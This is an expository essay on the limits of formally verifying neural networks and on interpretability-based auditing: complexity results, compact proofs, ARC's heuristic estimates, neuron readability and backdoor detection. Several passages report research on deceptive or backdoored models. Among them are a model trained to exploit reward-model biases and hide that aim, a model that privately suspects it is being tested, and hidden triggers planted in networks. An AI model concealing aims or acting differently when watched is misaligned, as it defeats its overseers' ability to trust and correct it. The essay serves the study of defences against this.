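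Some people argue that no amount of computing would be enough, usually citing Rice's theorem. The theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as never printing a certain word. No single method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property, because programs can run forever and no general method can distinguish a search that will never end from one that hasn't ended yet.

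A fixed network with a finite set of inputs is different. Each layer runs once and the computation stops, so a computer could in principle try every input and check every answer. In practice, even the digit reader has too many possible pictures to check them all.

Language models are closer to arbitrary programs because they can read their own output and continue from it. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) shows that transformers with a chain of thought can carry out any computation that a program can. Rice's theorem applies to such models if their reasoning can go on without limit. If a model's input and reasoning have a maximum length, there are only finitely many cases, so enumeration works again in principle.

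For finite cases, it matters whether any method is much faster than enumeration. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that checking even simple properties of networks built from ReLU neurons is NP-complete, a result that Großmann cites as a limit on verifying alignment. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" when given the right evidence, where "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

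The difficulty comes from the number of cases to check. Each relu neuron is either off, giving 0, or on, passing its total through unchanged. For any one combination of on and off neurons, the whole network is a linear formula, and a computer can quickly check whether any input that produces that combination breaks the property. But if the digit reader used relu, its 32 hidden neurons would have 2³² possible combinations, or about 4.3 billion, and every further neuron would double the number.

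A safety guarantee has to show that no bad input exists. Feng and Stiller prove that for leaks, when there are no random choices, deciding whether a bad prompt exists is NP-complete and certifying that none exists is co-NP-complete. One bad prompt is therefore enough to prove that a model leaks, but unless NP and co-NP are equal, no proof system can supply a short, quickly checkable certificate for every model that doesn't leak.

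Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, found a much harder case in transformers where each position in the text attends to only one other position, the one with the highest score, instead of a weighted mixture of many. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Unlike NP-completeness, this rules out a fast general method even if every problem in NP has a fast solution.

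The proof relies on counting. A small transformer can check that its input lists 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111 by comparing each number with the one before. Bergsträßer and colleagues stack such lists to build transformers that accept no input shorter than 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, although the transformers' size grows only as a power of n. For n = 10, that minimum length is a number with 309 digits. The result holds even for low-precision arithmetic, but it assumes that inputs have no maximum length. No real model will receive an input of 2^1024 symbols, so the theorem doesn't show that checking a model with a fixed input limit is this hard.

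### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness alone doesn't imply that the time needed grows exponentially. Even if P and NP differ, the best method could take longer than any fixed power of the problem's size and still be much faster than exponential. To conclude that the time is exponential, researchers usually assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis is that every method for solving it needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above 0.

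In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow's post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that the exponent in the new running time grows roughly as n · log log n / √(log n), which is smaller than any fixed fraction of n for large enough n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another such algorithm, which an internal Claude model found independently ten days before OpenAI's announcement.

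Arguments that used the hypothesis to infer exponential time therefore no longer work. A month earlier, Feng and Stiller had used it to argue that, for one kind of attention model, the time to certify must grow exponentially with the length of text that the early layers can combine. Their NP and co-NP results did not depend on it. Yao had concluded from a co-NP-completeness result that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe. Co-NP-completeness alone never implied this, and the assumption usually added to reach that conclusion is now known to be false.

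None of this makes networks easier to check today. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat the methods that practical solvers already use. P versus NP also remains open, and in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he advises against expecting AI to settle it soon.

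These hardness results all concern the worst networks in a class. Some networks may well be that hard to check, and cryptographers have shown that, under certain assumptions, a network's maker can plant behaviour that no efficient test will detect. But a particular network can be far easier to check. If small changes to a picture can switch only 5 of the digit reader's 32 neurons, a checker has to go through 32 combinations instead of 4.3 billion. The networks that language models wrote from specifications were similarly easy to certify because their structure let a checker merge most of the cases.

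Feng and Stiller show that the difficulty of certifying an attention model depends heavily on its structure. Suppose the early layers combine only short stretches of text, and a single attention head then averages the results over the whole prompt to choose between two outputs. A checker can move through the prompt tracking only the last few tokens, and with exact arithmetic it can check every allowed prompt quickly. If two layers each attend to the whole prompt, certification becomes co-NP-complete again, even with only one head per layer.

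## Proving properties of a network from an understanding of its weights

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest case of turning an understanding of a trained network's weights into a guarantee. It explains how a small transformer picks the largest number from a list, and uses that explanation to prove how often the transformer is right. The lead author is Jason Gross, not the Gross who compiled rules into weights. Paul Christiano, whom Ought credited for some of its ideas, gave the project its initial support.

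The network takes four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer, one attention head and 8,320 weights, which is fewer weights than the digit reader has. Gross and colleagues trained it 151 times from different random starting weights. On average, the trained copies were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

### How the network finds the largest number

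An attention head mixes information from several positions in the input, and its weights determine how much each position contributes. The head first computes a score sᵢ for each of the four numbers, then turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1:

shareᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃) + e^(s₄))

In the trained copies, the score rises by about 1.24 on average when a number goes up by 1. Since e^1.24 is about 3.4, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is 1 smaller. If the input is 10, 20, 30 and 31, about 77% of the attention goes to 31, 23% to 30 and almost none to the other two.

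Other weights turn this attention into scores for the 64 possible answers. Full attention to a number raises its score above the others by about 22 on average, so the head effectively copies what it attends to. In the example, 31 scores about (0.77 − 0.23) × 22 ≈ 12 points higher than 30. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about one input in 7,000.

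Ranking numbers by size and copying the top one are component roles that nobody assigned, and both appeared in all 151 copies.

The description is approximate, because the attention scores depend not only on the number receiving attention but also slightly on the last number in the list and on the order of the numbers. Removing the effect of order on attention changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%, so that effect does nothing useful. A direct path from the last number to the output also bypasses the head, but it makes little difference.

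### From an explanation to a proof

Each proof consists of a program that reads a network's weights and outputs a percentage, and a written argument that, whatever the weights are, this percentage is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, and don't count the time people spent studying the network. If the explanation behind the program is wrong about some network, the program will output a low percentage, which is still a valid lower bound on that network's accuracy.

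The program uses worst-case values for anything the explanation leaves out. Interpretability researchers often test whether a part of a network matters by removing it or replacing its output with an average, which they call ablation. Gross and colleagues use a "pessimal" version, replacing the part's output with whatever values would do the most damage. If the network still gives the right answer, it will do so whatever the part outputs.

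The simplest proof is to run the network on every input and count the correct answers. This proves the exact accuracy without any explanation of how the network works, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

A second proof uses the division into ranking, copying and the direct path. Because the head's output is a weighted average, the network does at least as well on a varied input as on the worst of certain simpler inputs made from it. For the input 5, 12, 40, 20, the simpler inputs keep 40 as the largest number and 20 in last place, and fill the other places with only 5s or only 12s. If the network is right on all of these, it must be right on the original, so the program only has to check combinations of three numbers. This proves that the network is right on at least 95.3% of inputs, using about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than running every input. The network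 is also right on most of the other 4.7%, but this proof can't show that.

Gross and colleagues shortened the proof again by avoiding combinations of three numbers. They relied on attention depending almost entirely on the size of the number receiving it. For numbers well below the largest, the program assumes the worst possible values. It also bounds several contributions to the answer separately. The proof takes about 2²¹ operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 70.2%.

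Bounding contributions separately can give a much looser bound than necessary. Suppose the train to one town costs 10 and a room there costs 0 or 1, while the train to another town is free and a room there costs 10 or 11. Every weekend costs at least 10, but adding the lowest train fare to the lowest room price gives a bound of 0, because the two prices belong to different towns. We can fix this by first adding each town's average room price to its train fare. Both towns then come to 10.5, and no room is more than 0.5 below its town's average, so the bound is 10 again. Gross and colleagues used the same trick on the network's contributions, and without it their 70.2% bound fell to 34.9%.

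| Proof | Operations | Numbers left unexplained | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Check pairs and assume the worst about the rest | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| The same without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 34.9% |
| Check pairs, with a crude bound on the direct path | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 0.0003% |

The third column counts the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour, given the structure the proof assumes. Running the network on every input assumes no structure, so it leaves a separate score for each of 64 answers to each of 16.8 million inputs. The proof in the last row covers only about 57 of those inputs. The direct path hardly affects the network's output, but a loose bound on it is enough to make the proof worthless.

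Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. When a strategy relied on the simple description of attention, the proved accuracy tended to be higher for the copies that fitted the description more closely, even when the proofs were equally long. The proved accuracy therefore partly measures how well people understand a particular network.

The method is most useful when nobody can run every input. For lists of 20 numbers, running them all would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The proof that checks combinations of three still establishes 88.4% on average, in under two minutes.

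These proofs guarantee correct answers on only a share of inputs, and even the 95.3% proof leaves about 787,000 lists of four on which the network might be wrong. In an interview with Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross said that the same strategy could give dangerous inputs more weight, or aim to prove that no bad input exists, but that the bounds might be much worse.

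### Why small errors ruin the bound

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues understood the main pattern in each, and what was left over looked like random noise. A program can calculate exactly how the leftovers affect the scores by multiplying the matrices out, or it can save time by bounding the leftovers in each matrix separately and assuming that they combine in the worst possible way. The exact calculation gives a maximum shift of only about 1.8 in one score relative to another. The quicker method gives a bound of about 97, which is too loose to prove anything about the network's answer.

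The problem gets worse with depth. Suppose each neuron multiplies each of 100 numbers from the previous layer by 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results, and each of those 100 numbers is off by 0.001. If the signs of the errors are unrelated to the signs of the weights, most of the errors cancel out, and the total error is typically √100 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.001, the same as before. If all the signs line up, the total error is 100 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.01. The real error would stay about the same from layer to layer, while the worst-case bound would grow tenfold with each layer, reaching 1,000 after six layers.

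In most networks the signs won't line up in every layer, but a proof has to rule that case out, so the program must check how the layers' weights combine. This is manageable when the layers only multiply and add. With ReLU neurons between the layers, the combined effect depends on which neurons are active. Gross agreed with Filan that checking every combination of active neurons could then take about as much work as running the network on every input.

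A trained network can therefore contain parts with clear roles and a remainder with no discernible role. Gradient descent won't necessarily remove the remainder if it doesn't hurt training performance, but a proof must still bound its effects.

Developers could try to remove the remainder before attempting a proof. Gross suggested further training to suppress noise that does nothing. He expected noise that one part of a network creates for another to be harder to deal with, since the part creating it may be doing important work. In that case, developers would have to rearrange the network so that its parts interfere little by design. At present, the interference is often small only by luck, and it is hard to prove that it is small without checking every pair of parts.

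### How far the proofs have reached

The first extensions were to other small networks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had given conflicting explanations of how such networks work, and Wu and colleagues found a third explanation that accounted for both teams' observations.

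To turn it into a proof, their program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates how far the ideal network scores the right answer above the runner-up, then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must be right. The ideal network is so symmetrical that running it once gives the margin for every input.

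This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but for roughly half, the lower bound it proved was 0%. Wu and colleagues investigated why the proofs had failed and found that the explanation didn't fit many of those networks.

Wu and colleagues also tried to build a proof from one of the earlier explanations, but the resulting bound was 0% for every network. Experiments that altered parts of a network had produced no evidence against that explanation. But when Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on a network where the explanation could not be true, they again found no evidence against it. The attempted proof therefore exposed a gap that the experiments had missed. Wu and colleagues do not treat a weak bound as strong evidence against an explanation, because the proof may have been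 wasteful.

Jaburi, Gross and two colleagues then worked on training networks further so that the networks match the explanations of them. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) listed their paper on this as forthcoming and wrote that nobody yet knew how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) attempts this for small language models that write simple stories. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activations in many layers of the first as combinations of a few "features" from one long list. In principle, a program could build a proof from these features automatically, so nobody would have to write one by hand for each model. The error bound passes from layer to layer as

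ε_l ≤ K_l · ε_(l−1) + δ_l

Here ε_l bounds the difference between the real activations in layer l and the crosscoder's description of them. K_l is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference, and δ_l is the new error that the layer adds. In the example with 100 inputs per neuron, K was 10. The resulting bounds were informative within a single layer of neurons but not for any whole model.

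Part of δ comes from several features acting on the same neuron. Penalising this raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but made the crosscoder's descriptions about 20% less accurate. Better crosscoders can reduce δ this way, but K depends on the language model, so errors from early layers would still grow.

Researchers often study a readable stand-in for part of a model because the original is too tangled. For larger models such as GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove only how far the stand-in can differ from the original over a region of activations around a given sentence, including versions with synonyms substituted. The bounds got worse in later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger real differences there, so loose proofs don't fully explain the worse bounds.

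Retraining one stand-in for GPT-2 cut its certified gap by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 strongest features could be proven to remain among the strongest throughout the region. The proofs cover one layer at a time because the tools can't yet handle a whole model.

### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross told Filan that he hadn't yet met a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs. But the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded and which funded the 2024 work, concluded from it that guarantees for large networks are unworkable, because a proof must rule out every harmful interaction between parts, including ones that nobody has reason to expect. Proving that something has no hidden structure is often hard. For example, we can get a good estimate of how many digits of π are zeros (a tenth) by treating the digits as random, but proving this is far harder.

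ARC's alternative is the heuristic argument, a best guess based on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. In the six-layer example, assuming that the signs are unrelated would give an estimated error of 0.001, instead of a bound of 1,000. ARC also made a heuristic estimate for the network that finds the largest number. The estimate roughly followed the proof that checks combinations of three, but approximated the errors instead of bounding them, and came much closer to the true accuracy.

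ARC judges such explanations by how much surprise they leave, measured in bits. One of its examples is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that always outputs "true". With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as the result of a coin flip, which gives 256 bits of surprise. Pointing out that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit and makes "true" the likelier output, so the total, including that bit, falls to about 107. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so one of them is always true. This takes 23 bits to state and leaves no surprise.

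In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but a heuristic argument need not be one. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are assumed to be independent, multiplying their probabilities gives 10⁻¹⁸. Testers would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one catastrophe, but only about three million to estimate each condition's probability separately. The weak point is the assumption of independence. If the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

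ARC's approach therefore gives up certainty. A newly discovered piece of structure can overturn the estimate, and a network with a hidden objective may have structure that nobody has found. As a safeguard, ARC proposes that an estimator should never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a simple argument predicts an average output of 0, and the estimator then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 each time. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average at 1, but ARC's estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ until someone gives a structural reason for the other outputs to be 1 too. This is sensible if a model might behave well only when it recognises a test.

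ARC conjectures that every kind of network has an estimator of this sort that does at least as well as random sampling with the same computing time, given a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation might be as long as the network and as hard to read. People would then have to trust the estimate without understanding the reasons for it, so this approach also lacks much of what Ought wanted from process-based systems.

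The best results so far are for networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that sometimes estimated probabilities to within 30%, even when they were 100 times too small for sampling to detect with similar computation. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure. In a personal account of ARC's work from June 2026, one of its researchers writes that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of finding and using such structure. ARC also has no precise definition of the "mechanistic" reasoning that its estimators are supposed to use.

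Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, but there is no such agreement on heuristic arguments. *Research update towards a law of iterated expectations* examined one formal standard for heuristic estimators and rejected it, because there were barriers to meeting it even with a small, simple set of arguments. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a problem that matters more for safety. A model's secret plan to deceive its developers may have no effect on its performance in training, so an explanation that only has to account for that performance could leave the plan out. It is unclear how to make sure the explanation includes the plan while still ignoring details that don't matter.

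ARC also plans to watch the network being trained and record new structure as it appears. Its researchers think this may be necessary because cryptography suggests that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that the finished code shows nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were like that, its training history would be useful after all for finding out what the weights do.

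Gross suggested to Filan that researchers prove what they can about the parts they understand and use sampling or heuristic arguments for the rest. This seems more promising than insisting on a proof of everything, but the final claim would be only as reliable as its unproved parts.

### Ignoring detail at the right scale

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, hope to keep worst-case bounds by showing that fine details stop mattering. A physicist can similarly describe a gas by its pressure and temperature without tracking each molecule. They borrow the idea from renormalisation, a set of methods in physics for describing a system at different scales. Physicists average over the finest details, rescale what is left and repeat. They call influences that shrink with each step "irrelevant". An influence that halves at every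 step, for example, is below a thousandth of its original size after ten steps. Influences that grow are "relevant" and have to stay in the description.

If researchers could show that the unexplained remainder in a network is irrelevant in this sense, they would know that its effects shrink instead of growing tenfold per layer. The February 2026 paper proposes a research programme to develop tools for showing this, but reports no bounds yet. It aims for "guarantees—or at least diagnostics" of when people can safely ignore fine detail.

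The first difficulty is deciding what "scale" means in a network. Physicists can use distance or energy, but a language model has several possible scales, such as the length of a stretch of text or how finely people divide the model's features. With a longer list of features, a general "scientist" feature may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues expect researchers will have to discover which scales are natural to a model, and they don't claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense used in physics.

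This approach gives up a complete account of the network and would guarantee properties only at a chosen level of detail. That would be enough for many purposes, but some small details have large effects. For example, a dishonest engineer could build a network that reads a 1 as a 9 when a cheque has a particular dot on it. A sound method would have to classify the weights that cause this misreading as relevant, even though they have no effect on almost all cheques.

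## What inspection of large models has shown

Nobody has proved much about a whole language model, because unexplained errors build up too quickly from layer to layer. Researchers who inspect large models therefore rely on weaker evidence. They try to identify what a model's parts do, and they test whether their tools can find a flaw that somebody has planted.

### Why neurons seemed unreadable

In the early 2020s, most researchers came to think that individual neurons in a large network don't have separate functions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the best-known example, a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Anthropic concluded that the individual neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding".

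The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of activations. Two neurons can hold three concepts this way:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer calculates how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in that concept's pair, adding the products and replacing a negative total with 0. If only A is present, the result is 1 for A and 0 for B and C. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the result is only 0.5 for each of them. The scheme therefore works well when concepts rarely occur together. But the first neuron helps represent all three concepts, so it has no clear meaning on its own.

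As the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, a neuron can respond to unrelated concepts even when the network has enough room to represent them without interference. For example, a network could represent two concepts across two neurons as the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). These directions are perpendicular, so the concepts don't interfere with each other, yet both neurons respond to both concepts.

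If individual neurons mix several features, researchers have to separate those features before they can study them. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations by their features, as a crosscoder does, but covers only one layer. The drawback is that researchers then study this description instead of the model itself.

### The case that neurons are readable after all

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped to find while working at OpenAI. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

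The last layer of Inception v1 had looked the worst, because people could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training pictures the same, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts. A small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. If lack of space made networks combine unrelated concepts in the same neuron, the smallest versions should have done this the most. These experiments are the most persuasive part of the essay, though they concern image models.

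For language models, the evidence is a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B. The audit treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90% of poles seemed to have one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

These figures depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as one job with an offshoot, but a stricter judge might count two. Weak activations raise the same difficulty, since a neuron for the Titanic also responds faintly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the overall percentage only a rough indication and doubts that much depends on where people draw the line. That may be right for understanding how networks learn, but the line matters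 more for safety, because a checker needs to know how a neuron will respond to the next input, and "one job with offshoots" doesn't specify what the offshoots include.

Other researchers were unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work internally. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, because people could know what nearly every neuron responds to and still have almost no idea how hundreds of thousands of them together produce an answer.

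### Measuring it

Goodfire followed the essay with more careful measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The model's performance therefore seems to depend mostly on a small share of strong activations, which are also the ones people find easiest to describe.

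They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in two ways. Given only the description, a language model was 95% accurate at telling random text apart from passages that made the neuron fire. This is an easy test, since a passage about Colorado is easy to distinguish from most random text. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values that a language model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The descriptions capture part of what the neurons do, but they also leave out a good deal.

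inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked how many neurons a model needs for each token if its loss may rise by no more than the same 2.9%. Across 23 open models, the answer depended on whether one looks at the share or the number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. Even if every one of those neurons had a single clear job, explaining one fragment of text would mean following 286,000 of them.

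The post raises another doubt, because in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens into similar groups. The researchers have not yet checked whether this also happens in the model Goodfire tested.

There is better support for the narrower claim that people can work with neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, added a different kind of measurement. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as at what makes it fire. Each neuron adds

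a · w

to a running list of numbers that the layers pass along. Here a is the neuron's activation and w is a list of numbers that training has fixed. Only a depends on the input, so the neuron always pushes in the direction w or directly against it.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, one neuron adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs cover two unrelated topics, hacking and the Bible, but its output is the same for both. An automatically generated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of the neurons involved represent something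 related to the fact.

### From a readable neuron to a checked role

These results weaken Ought's concession as a general claim about neural networks, since gradient descent seems to produce many parts with recognisable roles. They don't yet justify treating those parts like an engineer's components. Verifying a part's role requires predicting what it will do, including in unusual cases, and then confirming the prediction. Lehmann tested parts of small written networks this way, but tests on large models have so far mostly covered typical text.

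Harmful behaviour may occur mainly on rare text. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The second mode is harmless, but anyone who had looked at only a few hundred passages could easily have missed it. Average loss can't be used to detect rare behaviour either. Suppose that a secret trigger occurs once in 10 million tokens, that zeroing the weak activations adds 10 to the loss on that token, and that the model's average loss is 2. The average then rises by 0.000001, or 0.00005%, which is negligible next to the 2.9% that Goodfire was willing to accept.

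The connections between readable parts can also mislead. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Nicholas Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes parts that are strongly connected although they are never active together. Such a connection is probably a side effect of squeezing many signals through the same small space, though it looks as if it has a function. Anthropic's researchers had already found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens. They hope to identify and remove such interference, which would leave a simpler network to read. A safety auditor would have to be careful about what is removed, because a connection that millions of ordinary tokens never use may be how a hidden trigger works. The auditor can't distinguish that from interference using statistics on ordinary text.

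### An audit of a model with a planted flaw

Inspectors can test their tools on a model whose flaw somebody else knows. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025. They first trained a language model on invented research about the biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also exploited biases that it had seen only in the invented research, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim.

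Four teams had three days to investigate a model without knowing what aim it had acquired or how. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the aim, using sparse autoencoders, searches through the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal it. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find it.

Three out of four is an encouraging result, but it doesn't show how much the internal tools contributed, because the teams with the weights also had the data. Some text-only methods also worked on this model, such as writing the first words of its answer for it. When Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, a single agent found the aim in 13% of its investigations. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

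A newer tool gives a clearer idea of what looking inside can add. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to turn an activation into a written description and another copy to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original:

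activation h → text → rebuilt activation ĥ, with the difference between h and ĥ as small as possible

In an automated test on a deliberately misaligned model, agents that could read these descriptions did better than agents with other tools, and they could succeed without the training data, which outside auditors often lack. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions also revealed cases in which the model believed that someone was testing it but didn't say so, and behavioural tests are least informative about models that do this.

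However, the training does not require the descriptions to be true. It rewards text that lets the other copy rebuild the activation, so the two copies could come to use words in ways that differ from their ordinary meaning. Concept bottlenecks have the same weakness, since an output labelled "red head" can carry information about something else. Findings from such a tool should therefore be checked with independent methods, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with their findings about Claude.

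Individual neurons can help auditors too. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviour that the retraining had hidden. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A test that only asked the model questions would have missed the hidden knowledge. But for the simpler job of spotting harmful text, the neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

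Planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually add them in a short, separate round of training, and the investigators have good reason to expect a flaw. An aim that developed gradually over a long run of reinforcement learning might not leave such a distinct mark.

### Language models that read weights

Most of these tools examine activations, so they show only what happens on inputs someone has tried. The weights are the same for every input. In *Weight Oracles* (October 2026), Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt tried to train a language model to read the weights directly.

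A version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters was given the weights of tiny transformers, row by row. Each transformer had about 2,000 parameters. The model's first task was to work out from the weights what a transformer would answer. When it tried to do a whole block of the calculation at once, its accuracy stuck at 45%, which it could reach by ignoring the block's weights and using only the block's input. The researchers then split the work into five steps, each covering one set of weights, and left the rest of the arithmetic to ordinary code. Accuracy rose to 99% on transformers the model had not seen.

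The next task was to find backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network give an answer of the attacker's choice. The reader had trained on about 4,400 networks with harmless peculiarities and none with backdoors. The researchers then tested it on 50 clean networks and 50 with a backdoor. It scored 0.93, the probability that it rates a random network with a backdoor as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5.

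The reader would be less useful in practice than that result suggests. At a setting that catches 94% of the backdoors, it also flags 20% of clean networks. If 10 networks in 1,000 had a backdoor, it would flag about 9 of them and 198 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in 20 would be real.

On a mixture of four kinds of backdoor, including some designed to escape detection, the score fell to 0.81. Simple statistical detectors were less reliable. One scored 0.93 on the kind of backdoor that suited it but 0.45 on a much fainter version. The reader scored between 0.74 and 0.89 on all four kinds, which is useful when the type of attack is unknown.

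Training the reader to carry out a network's calculations first made it worse at finding flaws, contrary to what one would expect, and lowered its score on the mixture from 0.81 to 0.73. Kabra and colleagues say that the reader detects statistical traces of backdoors rather than the mechanism behind them. So it doesn't yet understand the networks in the way a proof would require. The method also becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters, far below the size of any model that people are worried about.

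### How much to expect from inspection

Some researchers still aim at full understanding. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 people work on this full time. Turner and colleagues describe the hope as reading a network "the way we read a computer program", with an account of each part that holds in every context. Such an account would cover untested inputs, which makes it attractive for safety. Cammarata thinks the prospects are much better than they seemed, partly because AI agents can now run enormous numbers of experiments on neurons.

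People might not need to understand a model completely. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could perhaps run only that part and discard the rest, without having to prove the rest harmless. But this works only if "understood" is defined strictly, because part of a model's behaviour may depend on the exact values of its activations, which a short description leaves out. Even a well-understood 99.9% would contain a vast number of special rules, which might combine in ways nobody had foreseen.

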